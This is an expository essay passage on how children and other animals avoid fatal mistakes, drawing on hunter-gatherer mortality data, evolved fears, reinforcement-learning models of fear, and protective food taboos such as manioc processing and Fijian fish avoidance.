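Italian and Austrian children live near hospitals, in homes that adults can fit with gates and locks. If children's mistakes do little harm even without these protections, that should be visible in societies that lack them.

Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, studied child mortality in hunter-gatherer and historical populations. On average, about 27 percent of infants died before their first birthday and about 47 percent of children died before puberty, according to figures that Quillette (2018) reproduces, so only a small majority survived childhood. Volk and Atkinson also found that human children died at about the same rate as young Old World monkeys, and at a higher rate than young orangutans or bonobos.

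But most of these children didn't die from anything they had tried. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, compared causes of death in several hunter-gatherer and small farming societies. Among 1,263 deaths before age 15, illness caused about 65 percent, violence (including infanticide) about 17 percent, and accidents about 8 percent. Since a little over 40 percent of hunter-gatherer children died before 15, very roughly 3 or 4 percent of all children would have died in accidents.

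A closer look at one group gives a similar result. Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007), in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, interviewed Hiwi foragers in Venezuela about their relatives and recorded 66 deaths of children aged 1 to 9. Disease caused about two-thirds of these deaths, and accidents caused nine, or about 14 percent. The interviews covered about 2,260 years of childhood in total, so around 4 children in 1,000 died in an accident each year. Over the nine years from a child's first birthday to its tenth, the risk was about 3.5 percent.

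That world looks more forgiving when one considers single actions than when one considers a whole childhood. If a Hiwi child did ten new things a day, as the toddler in the previous section did, a yearly risk of 4 in 1,000 would come to about one in 900,000 for each new thing, so nearly all of the child's mistakes must have been survivable. But small risks like these add up, as the survival formula predicts, and a 3.5 percent chance of a fatal accident before the age of ten would horrify a modern parent.

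Not all of these deaths came from the child's own actions. Hill and colleagues count drowning, falls, burns, choking and getting lost as accidents, and a child could bring about any of these by exploring. But they also count people who suffocated, died in hunting accidents or were killed while sleeping, and somebody else may have been responsible for those deaths. This matters most for babies, because about 3 percent of Hiwi children died in accidents before their first birthday, when most of them could barely move around. For older children, 3.5 percent is probably an upper limit on accidental deaths caused by their own mistakes.

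The figure may also be too low. Stomach and gut infections killed many Hiwi, and a toddler can catch one by putting something dirty in its mouth. Such a death counts as disease, even though it started with the child trying something. Nobody seems to have a way to separate these cases from infections the child could not have avoided.

Modern totals have the same problem on a larger scale. Culasso and colleagues cite an older estimate that injuries kill about 950,000 children worldwide every year. That number includes children who made no mistake, such as passengers in car crashes, so it reflects the dangers around children as well as the danger of their own experiments.

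We also can't tell from the death rates why the other children survived. Adults in some forager societies let small children handle knives and play near fires, and Hill and colleagues list both burns and stabbing oneself among the fatal accidents. Children who were unharmed may have been lucky in their surroundings, but they may also have been afraid of the fire or listened to warnings about the knife. The Hiwi lived among jaguars, anacondas, caimans and piranhas, which are dangerous for a child who learns only by trying things. Some of these animals did attack people, yet Hill and colleagues recorded no deaths from predators at any age.

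## The caution that evolution supplies before experience

People who die in a jaguar attack learn nothing from it, but their deaths can still change what later generations are born with. Suppose that half the children in a population tend to approach large cats, that the other half keep away, and that children inherit these tendencies from their parents. Suppose also that large cats kill 1 percent of the careless children in each generation before they can have children of their own. After n generations, the ratio of careless to cautious children has fallen from 1 to

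(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

The survival formula also describes how quickly a careless tendency disappears. After 100 generations about 27 percent of children are careless, and after 500 generations fewer than 1 percent. Nearly all the children in that last generation keep away from large cats, although they may never have seen one hurt anybody.

This caution comes from the deaths of many careless children. With 1,000 births per generation, the cats would kill nearly 700 of them over the 500 generations. If the cats were half as deadly, carelessness would take twice as long to become equally rare, and the cats would kill about as many children in that time.

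Australian sleepy lizards are a likely example of caution that evolution supplies before experience. *From anecdote to evidence* reports that they try to escape when they smell smoke. Fires typically return to their habitats every 20 to 100 years, and the lizards live for about 50, so some never experience one. The lizards in the experiment came from a site that had not burned for more than 50 years. The researchers caught them as adults, so they can't be sure that none had experienced a fire, but captive-born lizards at a zoo have also reacted to the smell of a burnt lunch.

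Inherited protection can take forms other than fear of a particular thing. Mahajan and Seymour use an older list of six kinds of innate knowledge, which includes an animal's first expectations, its tendency to experiment, and the system that determines what feels good or bad, of which pain is a part. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, cites work from the 1960s reporting that people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood. Their parents and doctors presumably give them plenty of warnings, so warnings seem to be a poor substitute for pain.

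### Being ready to learn a fear

Evolution can also supply preparedness, an inherited readiness to fear or avoid certain things, or to learn to do so quickly. In the classic demonstration, which the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966, rats drank flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. Some then became ill from radiation or a drug, and others got an electric shock. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavor but not the light and noise, while the rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

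A learner without a prior could not tell which of these signals had caused the sickness. The rats were born ready to connect sickness with taste, which spares them many dangerous experiments. Later work showed that rats can make the connection after one meal, even if the sickness comes hours later. People do something similar. Nesse mentions people who feel sick at the smell of peppermint schnapps after once drinking too much of it.

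Taste aversion only helps an animal that survives its first dose, and neophobia, the fear of new things, makes it more likely to survive. A rat that takes a small bite of an unfamiliar food and then waits may get only a stomach ache from a poison that would have killed it in a full meal. In reinforcement learning terms, neophobia gives untried actions a low starting value, while the optimistic method gives them a high one. Mahajan and Seymour warn that such priors, though useful early on, may generalize too widely when circumstances change.

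Fear of snakes is the best-known case of preparedness in primates. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka and Michael Cook worked with rhesus monkeys that had been raised in a laboratory and showed little fear of snakes. After watching wild-raised monkeys panic at a snake, the laboratory monkeys became afraid too. The researchers then edited videos so that a panicking monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched these videos came to fear the toy snake but not the flowers.

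The monkeys inherited a readiness to fear snakes, but they needed another monkey to trigger it. A young monkey that met its first snake alone would have had little protection. It is therefore hard to attribute the fear to inheritance or social learning alone. The two may have evolved together, a possibility some researchers have explored in simulations.

Human infants may be similarly prepared to be wary of plants, many of which are poisonous or have thorns. Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn found in 2014 that infants between 8 and 18 months old took longer to touch plants than other objects, including unfamiliar ones. But the delay offers little protection if the infant then grabs the plant anyway. It is also hard to prove that the reluctance is inborn, since even an eight-month-old may have learned it from having houseplants taken away.

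### Heights, the hard case

One would expect people to inherit a fear of heights, because falls have presumably killed primates for millions of years and a cliff looks much the same to every generation.

The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested infants on a "visual cliff", a table with a transparent top. On one side, a patterned surface lies directly under the top. On the other, it lies about four feet below, so the baby sees a drop but can't fall. As Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) recount in *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Gibson and Walk concluded that animals and human infants avoid drop-offs as soon as they can be tested. But the usual test is whether a baby will crawl across to its mother, so the babies tested have already had some practice at crawling.

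Practice at crawling matters. According to Anderson and colleagues, mothers consistently report that babies who have just started crawling would plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody stopped them, and that they begin to avoid drop-offs two to four weeks later. Babies can see depth well before that. When researchers lower six-month-olds who can't yet crawl towards the shallow side of the visual cliff, the babies stretch out their arms to land. They don't do this over the deep side, but they seem quite happy there.

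Dahl and colleagues, whose work Anderson and colleagues review, tested the effect of practice by randomly assigning babies who couldn't crawl either to learn to drive a small motorized cart or to get no such experience. The training lasted 15 days, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. When the researchers lowered the babies onto the visual cliff, the drivers' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides than the other babies' did, which suggests that the drivers had become warier of the drop.

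Babies don't seem to learn this from painful falls. Among infants who can crawl, Anderson and colleagues find little or no relation between how much an infant has fallen and whether it avoids heights. They suggest instead that a baby who moves around learns to keep its balance by using the way walls and floors stream past at the edges of its vision. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are far away, so the streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady. In line with this, the cart drivers responded more strongly to moving walls, and driving made them warier of the drop only to the extent that it strengthened this response.

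If this is right, babies learn from experience to avoid a deadly mistake without making it. They inherit the balance system, ordinary movement tunes it, and they become wary of cliffs as a result.

Karen Adolph, whose laboratory ran the walking studies in the previous section, doubts that infants are afraid of heights at all. She and a colleague tested infants on real slopes and drops, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, report that experienced crawlers aged 12 months could distinguish safe from risky slopes to within 2 degrees, and safe from risky drops to within a centimeter. Infants of the same age who had just started walking walked over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75 percent of trials and over a 90-centimeter drop on 50 percent. When experimenters placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the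 top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

An infant with a general fear of heights should still have it after learning to stand. Adolph told The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015) that such a fear wouldn't produce four separate learning curves, for sitting, crawling, "cruising" along furniture and walking. She thinks infants are learning what their bodies can do in each posture, and that this learning doesn't require fear. The Psychologist describes another of her findings, that toddlers are as wary of a short drop as of a long one. They respond to the chance of falling, but apparently not to how badly the fall would hurt them.

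The two camps agree that wariness of heights depends on experience of moving around, though they disagree about whether it is an emotion and how far it carries over from one posture to the next. Unlike human babies, mice seem to be born with a fear of heights. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, mice that had never been on a raised platform became more fearful the higher it was, up to about 20 centimeters, but height made no difference in the dark.

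The paper on the cart experiment suggests that late wariness is an advantage, because infants explore more when they worry less about consequences. It is an advantage only if somebody is there to catch them for several weeks each time they learn a new way of moving.

### Why most alarms can be false

Where animals do have inherited fears, the fears often seem excessive. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains this by comparing the costs of two mistakes. If fleeing gives complete protection, an animal should flee whenever

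chance of danger > cost of fleeing / cost of an attack

In his example, an animal uses 100 calories fleeing from a possible lion and loses 10,000 if it is attacked, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. Suppose it hears 100 noises, each with a 2 percent chance of coming from a lion. Running every time uses 10,000 calories. Staying put loses 20,000 on average, because about two of the noises will come from lions. The animal is therefore better off running every time, even though about 98 of the flights are unnecessary.

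Nesse concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. That is true for noises at the threshold, but a louder noise is more likely to be a lion, so the overall share of false alarms should be somewhat lower.

The rule measures a lion attack in calories, even though lions kill, and it works only if death counts as a finite loss. If the loss were infinite, the animal would have to run from every sound until it starved. In terms of natural selection, the loss is finite, because death removes only the descendants the animal would still have had.

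Too little fear is also harmful. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) suggest that some people may have a disorder of too little anxiety. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) cite evidence that people who are not very prone to anxiety have worse long-term survival than people who are moderately prone to it, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults.

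### Why excess caution goes uncorrected

The smoke detector rule assumes that the animal knows the odds. An animal that overestimates a danger may never find out, because it stays away and learns nothing more, whereas one that underestimates the danger keeps approaching and soon discovers its mistake. This is called the "hot stove effect", after a cat Mark Twain described that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

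Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating what has worked biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options that look worse at first than they are. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner try an option less, rather than avoid it completely.

Meacham and Bergstrom give the example of a fox that finds burrows and must decide whether to dig. The fox gains 1 point for a rabbit and loses 1 for a badger. In good country a quarter of burrows contain badgers, and in bad country three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking good and bad country are equally likely. After one badger, it puts the chance of bad country at 75 percent, but it should still dig again, because what it learns could help it for the rest of its life. Once the badgers it has found outnumber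 the rabbits by two, the chance is 90 percent and the fox should give up.

This is the best possible strategy, and it still leaves many foxes wrong. After 20 burrows, 11.1 percent of the foxes in good country believe that they are probably in bad country, while only 0.2 percent of those in bad country make the opposite mistake. The first figure is easy to check. In good country, the chance of ever being two badgers ahead is

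(0.25 / 0.75)² = 1/9 ≈ 11.1 percent

A more optimistic fox would make this mistake less often, but it would lose more on average by digging up too many badgers. The badgers in this model never kill the fox. If they did, some overconfident foxes would die before correcting their mistake, and the surviving foxes would be more timid on average.

Like an unlucky experience, an inherited fear can keep someone from learning that a thing is harmless, because they may never go near enough to find out.

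Adults seem to behave rather like the timid foxes when one mistake can end a game. In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) asked 61 people to pick numbers that would score highly under a hidden rule. A score below a red line ended the round. People first looked for numbers that seemed safe and then chose the most promising of those. They showed little interest in testing numbers that could have revealed a larger safe range, but a round lasted only ten choices, so they had little time to benefit from such a discovery. In a second experiment with 62 people, many still avoided low scores even when these no longer ended the round.

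### A fear that fades as the learner finds out more

It would help if fear were strong in unfamiliar places and weaker once the learner knew its way around. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built a model that does this. One part is an ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates how much reward, minus pain, each action will bring. The other part is a fear system, which learns only how much pain to expect in each state and pushes the learner to withdraw. In simplified form, the learner's tendency to take an action is

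(1 − ω) × learned value of the action + ω × push from fear

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, and the push applies only to actions that count as withdrawing.

The weight given to fear depends on how surprising recent events have been. The model keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, regardless of whether they were good or bad. It multiplies this average by a constant and caps the result at 1. In the main simulation the constant was 6.5, so an average error of 0.1 would give fear a weight of 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 a weight of 0.13. As the learner's predictions improve, fear's control over its behavior gradually declines.

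The learner has to discover for itself what is painful. Withdrawal responses that the researchers trained beforehand stand in for evolution, along with the separate memory for pain. The learner keeps its memory of pain even when a big reward follows, which in an ordinary learner can cancel the pain out.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model in a grid with a goal worth 1 point and painful squares that each subtracted 0.1. With a fixed weight of 0.5 for fear, the learner accumulated less pain than with 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. With a weight of 0.9, it did badly on both measures because it wandered instead of heading for the goal. The version with a flexible weight was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5, and much faster. Its weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero, because 10 percent of moves went in the wrong direction at random and continued to produce surprises.

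Another simulation showed that too much fear can limit learning. The learner could turn left for a reward of 0.1 points, or turn right for a reward of 1 but lose at least 0.5 crossing a painful patch. A learner without the fear system went each way about equally often. As the researchers increased the fixed weight on fear, the learner turned left more often and learned less about the value of the path on the right, much as in the hot stove effect.

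The evidence that people work this way is weaker. Twenty-eight volunteers in virtual reality met a series of jellyfish and chose each time whether to touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back. A wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, volunteers got a shock half the time whatever they chose in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the right choice prevented the shock 80 percent of the time. If the theory is correct, fear should have made people pull back too often at first and less often later.

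Direct measures of people's choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. The support comes from comparing models, where one with flexible fear fit the data better than one with fixed fear. But the biggest improvement came from adding a constant preference, which for most people was for touching the jellyfish. Uncertainty also fell from the first half to the second for everyone, so the flexible-fear model may have picked up some other change that comes with practice. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable, and that a single system with a stronger dislike of pain might behave in much the same way.

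The simulations are good evidence that flexible fear improves the balance between safety and speed where mistakes hurt. They don't show how to avoid a mistake that is fatal the first time, because the simulated learner had to feel pain in a place before it could fear it.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an artificial agent a fear of something it hadn't yet experienced. The agent had to reach a goal along a simulated sidewalk, and a fatal step ended the attempt without a penalty to learn from. The researchers trained a memory system on 38 short sequences of moves towards the danger and 38 harmless ones. The agent then lost points whenever its recent moves looked too much like the dangerous ones. With a medium threshold for this fear, its attempts lasted 135 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150, compared with 115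 for an agent without fear. But the agent with fear almost never reached the goal. A version that reacted to single images lost points so often that dying early became its best option, and its attempts lasted only 61 steps.

### Which dangers inherited caution can cover

Sanchez and colleagues could choose which danger to warn their agent about. Natural selection works slowly, and only through past deaths. Meacham and Bergstrom note that natural selection may be able to build in the link between a warning sign and a danger if conditions are the same from place to place and extremely stable over many generations. Otherwise, each animal has to learn the link for itself.

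Household electricity has been around for about six generations. Even if it had killed 1 percent of careless children in each generation, far more than it does, a careless share that started at 50 percent of the population would have fallen only to about 48.5 percent. It would therefore be surprising if children were born afraid of power sockets. A rare danger can still produce inherited caution if it recurs over enough generations, as fire apparently has in sleepy lizards.

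For evolution to instill caution about a danger, caution must also improve people's chances of surviving it. A danger that kills careful and careless people at the same rate doesn't make the next generation more careful, and one that kills everyone leaves no descendants to inherit a fear of it. The lack of an inborn fear is therefore no evidence that something is safe.

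## How people learn from others which mistakes kill

Children aren't born afraid of power sockets, but a parent can warn them in one sentence. In the earlier example of the large cats, nearly 700 careless children died over 500 generations before almost everyone kept away by instinct. When people can talk, a single death may be enough to teach people to keep away, and the warning can reach a whole village the same day.

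Learning from other people's fatal mistakes takes four steps:

1. Something harms a person.
2. Somebody connects the harm with its cause, or at least notices who stays healthy and who doesn't.
3. A rule forms, such as "never eat the white mushrooms".
4. People who never saw the harm copy the rule.

Above all, someone who witnessed the harm must live long enough to tell others or show them by example. This can be the victim, if they recover. Finding the cause is easiest when the harm follows quickly and happens often. *Food taboos* suggests that some taboos began when people noticed how a companion changed after eating a certain food, such as shrimp, which gives some people an allergic reaction. A rule can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as long as it identifies roughly the right thing to avoid. It will spread only if people spend time together, trust each other, and don't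 find it too much trouble to follow.

Crows can also learn about danger from one another, without language. *Social learning and culture in birds* (Aplin, Crates and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people wearing distinctive masks captured American crows. Crows then mobbed anyone who wore such a mask, and the habit lasted at least five years and spread to young crows and others that had no experience of the masks. The flock would have learned nothing about masks from a crow that vanished with no other crow nearby.

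### Whether infants take advice

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes a 1980s experiment in which crawling 12-month-olds faced a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 centimeters, while their mothers stood on the far side making either a happy or a fearful face. When the mother looked happy, 74 percent of the infants crossed, and when she looked afraid, none did.

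This is weaker evidence that infants heed warnings than it seems. Eleven of the 17 infants whose mothers looked afraid started across the glass before turning back, and at a real edge they would have fallen. Most of the infants also didn't look at their mothers before crossing, and about 40 percent of those who began the experiment didn't finish it.

Karasik and her coauthors therefore tested 30 infants on a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimeters, with an experimenter ready to catch the infants. They first found the largest drop each infant could manage. Then, regardless of the drop's height, each mother encouraged her infant to come down on some trials and discouraged it on others, using whatever words, gestures and expressions she liked.

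Experienced walkers, aged 18 months, followed their mothers' advice only on drops at the limit of their ability. They walked off a 1-centimeter step even when their mothers told them not to, and they rarely walked off a dangerous drop even when their mothers called them. Experienced crawlers, aged 12 months, behaved similarly, but also followed advice on drops a little below their limit.

Infants who had just learned to walk did much worse. When their mothers discouraged them, they still walked off the 90-centimeter drop on 30 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent when their mothers encouraged them. On drops 6 centimeters beyond their limit, discouragement made no clear difference, and they stepped off more than half the time either way. Only ten infants were new walkers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The new walkers had apparently noticed the warnings, because infants in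 all three groups hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them.

So the warnings helped least with the infants who most needed them. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers don't realize that they don't know what to do. The theoretical learner that asks a mentor for help has the same difficulty, since it must first recognize that it needs help. Experience seems to help infants recognize when they need advice. Experienced 18-month-old walkers who were put in slippery Teflon-soled shoes began to take their mothers' advice even on shallow slopes that they would normally have judged for themselves.

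Infants also pick up fears of particular things. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies in which a parent reacted to something new, usually a toy or a stranger, in front of an infant. In most of them, researchers told the parents how to react, so shared genes can't explain the results. When 19 of the studies were combined, infants showed more fear after seeing a parent's fear (by 0.39 standard deviations) and avoided the new thing more (by 0.46). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average infant who saw a parent's fear was more avoidant than about two-thirds of the infants in the comparison groups.

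That is a moderate effect, and individual studies often did not detect it. Only 6 of 17 found a clear effect on fear, and 11 of 21 found one on avoidance. The comparison was nearly always with a cheerful parent, so part of the difference may be due to smiles making infants bolder.

### What children remember about danger

Older children can learn about a danger that isn't in front of them. In 2012, the anthropologists H. Clark Barrett and James Broesch published a study of children in Los Angeles and children of the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. According to Bang Science's *Fear and Learning in Los Angeles* (2012), the researchers showed the children photographs of 16 animals and told them each animal's name, whether it ate meat or plants, and whether it was dangerous. They tested the children immediately and again a week later.

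The Shuar children answered 88 percent of the questions about danger correctly at first and 83 percent after a week. On questions about diet, they scored 63 percent and then 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The children in Los Angeles did about as well, although they had little to fear from wild animals. One lesson was enough to teach children in both places which animals to avoid, without being hurt.

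Barrett and Broesch see this as preparedness, an inherited readiness to learn about dangerous animals. But children may simply find danger more interesting than diet, and more recent evidence suggests the advantage isn't limited to ancient threats. In *The “what” and “where” of the threat superiority effect in children’s memory*, Lhoste, Bonin and colleagues (2026) had 88 French children aged 5 to 10 play a card-matching game and later asked which pictures they remembered. Even the 5-year-olds remembered dangerous animals better than harmless ones. The children also remembered modern threats, such as guns, better than threats their distant ancestors could have met, such as tornadoes. This is useful because warnings matter most for dangers too new for people to have evolved a fear of them.

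Children need to remember warnings because adults are often not with them. For *Social Networks and Knowledge Transmission Strategies among Baka Children, Southeastern Cameroon* (2018), Gallois, Lubbers and colleagues asked 58 children aged 5 to 16 in a forest community whom they had been with when they hunted, gathered, fished or farmed. The children had been alone on 62 percent of these occasions, many of them short trips to check snares. They had been with only other children on 26 percent and with a parent or grandparent on 5 percent.

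These children also get few lessons. Lew-Levy, Milks and colleagues (2020) report in *Where innovations flourish* that hunter-gatherer children learn mostly by exploring, watching and joining in. For example, Baka children help with butchering, where they can listen to the adults and get them to explain things.

### A slow poison

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, but they contain compounds that release cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints an account by Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution. His account describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make the root safe. They scrape, grate and wash it to separate the liquid, the starch and the fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fiber for two more days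 before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

Simply boiling the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent vomiting and diarrhea. A woman who tried this shortcut would save hours, and her family would seem healthy. But enough cyanide would remain to cause goiter, nerve damage or paralysis years later.

Some made-up numbers show why trial and error works so badly here. Suppose that 5 percent of people who take the shortcut fall ill within ten years, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. Someone who watches 20 neighbors take the shortcut for ten years has a

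0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

chance of seeing none of them fall ill. Even if one does, the observer has to pick out manioc from everything else that happened to that neighbor in ten years. By the time anyone has the answer, the damage may be permanent. *Farmers’ perceptions on the causes of cassava root bitterness* describes konzo, a disease linked to cyanide from badly processed cassava, as an irreversible paralysis of the legs.

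A girl who copies every step of her mother's recipe avoids all this without knowing which steps matter. Copying a useless step wastes a little time, but leaving out a vital one could cripple her family, so by the smoke detector principle it makes sense to copy even the steps that seem pointless. In experiments that Henrich reviews, people shown how to get a reward out of a box copy unnecessary steps, even when they are alone and after experimenters have told them not to.

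Henrich concludes that natural selection has favored people who trust tradition over their own judgment. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin offer a simpler explanation for the manioc recipe. The hard early steps have an obvious purpose, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step is mostly a two-day wait. Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research on Tukanoan manioc, told Mercier and Morin that this step gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. A woman might therefore wait because she prefers the bread that way.

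Mercier and Morin admit that people may have acquired this preference by growing up with the bread, and suggest a taste test with people from other cultures. Their objection weakens the case for blind copying, but the recipe is just as protective either way. If they are right, part of the recipe may have spread without anyone noticing the harm. A family that waited because it liked sour bread would have been healthier, and others may have copied it because it was doing well.

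### Fish that pregnant women avoid

The second example is better measured. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of these fish carry ciguatera, a toxin that single-celled organisms produce and that builds up in large predatory fish. Of 60 adults, 58 percent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The poisoning is occasionally fatal, and the toxin can also harm a fetus or pass to a baby through breast milk.

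Local taboos forbid pregnant women to eat certain sea animals. More than 87 percent of the women reported taboos on the toxic animals on the researchers' list: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Hardly anyone reported a taboo on staple foods such as yams. While breastfeeding, when they needed more food, many women dropped the taboos on shark and turtle, which are less toxic.

The researchers then asked 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and about every time they had suffered fish poisoning.

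| Period of a woman's adult life | Chance of fish poisoning per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0 percent | – |
| Pregnant | 4.3 percent | 39 percent |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8 percent | 31 percent |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7 percent | 61 percent |

Henrich and Henrich report a 30 percent reduction during pregnancy, which matches the figure for the last 28 weeks. That figure is fairer than one for the whole pregnancy, because nausea puts many women off all fish in the first three months.

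The taboos may not explain the whole reduction. Nearly all the women followed them, so there was no comparison group of pregnant women without taboos, and the women may also have changed their diets in other ways. But breastfeeding women reported craving fish and needed extra food, which should have raised their risk.

A woman can benefit from these taboos without knowing anything about toxins in breast milk, but the danger is easier to recognize than that of boiled manioc. Fish poisoning is common and follows soon after a meal, and Fijians discuss it openly. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* reports that local people consider one kind of moray eel toxic in the season when edible seaworms appear, and believe the poison is in a black spot on its backbone. Fishing communities in Madagascar instead associate eating moray with witchcraft, according to *Antenatal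 Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link*, although avoiding it may still protect mothers and babies.

The Fijian rules also cover some harmless food. Between about 13 and 37 percent of pregnant women avoided octopus, pork, freshwater eel and a few other foods. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but villagers see them as similar to morays. Women who avoided them tended to know the other rules less well, and had probably filled a gap in what they had heard with a reasonable guess.

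### When copying makes a population better off

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argued that people rely so much on each other's knowledge because natural selection favors copying when finding things out alone is difficult or dangerous.

To see why, suppose that doing the right thing is worth 10 points and doing the wrong thing is worth 0. People who learn alone always find the right thing, but pay a cost of c points in time, injuries and risk of death. People who copy pay nothing, but what they copy still works only with probability q. Copying is better on average when

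10q > 10 − c, or q > 1 − c/10

If learning alone loses a person 4 points, a rule is worth copying only if it is right more than 60 percent of the time. When the loss rises to 9 points because experimenting often kills, even a rule that is right 11 percent of the time is worth copying.

In 1988, another anthropologist, Alan Rogers, showed that this doesn't necessarily leave the population better off. Suppose that learning alone costs 4 points, so that lone learners get 6, and that the world changes in a tenth of all generations, which makes all the old rules useless. The first copiers do very well. Nearly everyone they could copy has learned alone, so their rules are right 90 percent of the time and they average 9 points. Copying therefore spreads. But then copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose rules may be out of date. If s is the share of copiers, the chance that a copied rule works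 settles where

q = 0.9 × [(1 − s) + s × q]

When five people in six are copiers, q is 0.6. Copiers then average 6 points, the same as lone learners, so copying stops spreading. The whole population also averages 6, as it did before anyone copied. If learning alone took away 9 points, the same process would leave everyone averaging 1. Natural selection can favor copying even though copying makes people no safer on average.

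Boyd and Richerson replied that Rogers's copiers are unrealistically simple. Copying does raise the average if it makes people's own learning cheaper or more accurate, for example because they copy only when they can't easily judge for themselves. The experienced 18-month-olds did this when they took advice only at the limit of their ability. People can also copy first and learn alone only if the copied rule fails. In the example, everyone then ends up with the right rule, so the next generation's copied rules work 90 percent of the time, and the average is

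0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 points

This answers Rogers well when a bad rule fails visibly and does little harm. It works poorly for deadly mushrooms, which kill people before they can correct an outdated rule, and for slow poisons, whose harm people don't notice for years.

Choosing carefully whom to copy may help more with those dangers. In Fiji, most women had learned their taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a third mentioned other elders and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" with a reputation for knowing about medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned their own experience or observation. When the researchers asked people in two villages to name the wise women, 60 people named the same one. Copying such women can keep a village's rules from deteriorating, even if nobody knows which rules matter, but Henrich and Henrich acknowledge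 that this works only if the women people admire tend to have better rules than most.

### How the knowledge fails

A rule can go out of date when the danger changes. Drought greatly increases the cyanide in cassava, so a way of preparing the roots that is adequate in a normal year may not be in a dry one. Hunger also makes the method harder to follow. In Kahemba, a district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people should soak the roots for three or four nights and then dry them in the sun. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often take shortcuts during droughts or when trade in cassava is heavy, and that up to 20 percent of people in some villages are said to have konzo.

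People can also become less careful about following a rule that works well, because there are no recent victims to remind them why they follow it. In a passage from *Factfulness* that a reader quotes below Mercier and Morin's essay, the physician Hans Rosling describes an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned by it. After a terrible harvest, the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry, and ate roots straight from the fields.

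It is also hard to introduce a better rule when people rarely see the harm it prevents. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* describes an attempt to teach villagers in Mozambique an additional way to remove cyanide from cassava flour. In two of the villages, 30 to 40 percent of households adopted it, and in the third even fewer did. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where new cases of konzo appeared every year, 68 to 94 percent did. The Mozambican villages had had normal rainfall and few or no new cases, so people saw little reason to use the method, although the next drought could bring the disease back.

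Harmful customs spread the same way as useful ones. In Komodo District in Indonesia, mothers learn from their own mothers not to give small children fish, because they believe it causes allergies and upset stomachs. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that, in the wet season, 32 percent of mothers ate fish when their child did not, so the children missed out on a nutritious food. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, some women blamed ringworm and other childhood illnesses on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* notes that no research has established this link.

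These customs can last because of something like the hot stove effect. A mother who obeys the taboo never finds out that the food is harmless. If she breaks it and her child later falls ill, as most children do at some point, she may take the illness as proof that the food is dangerous.

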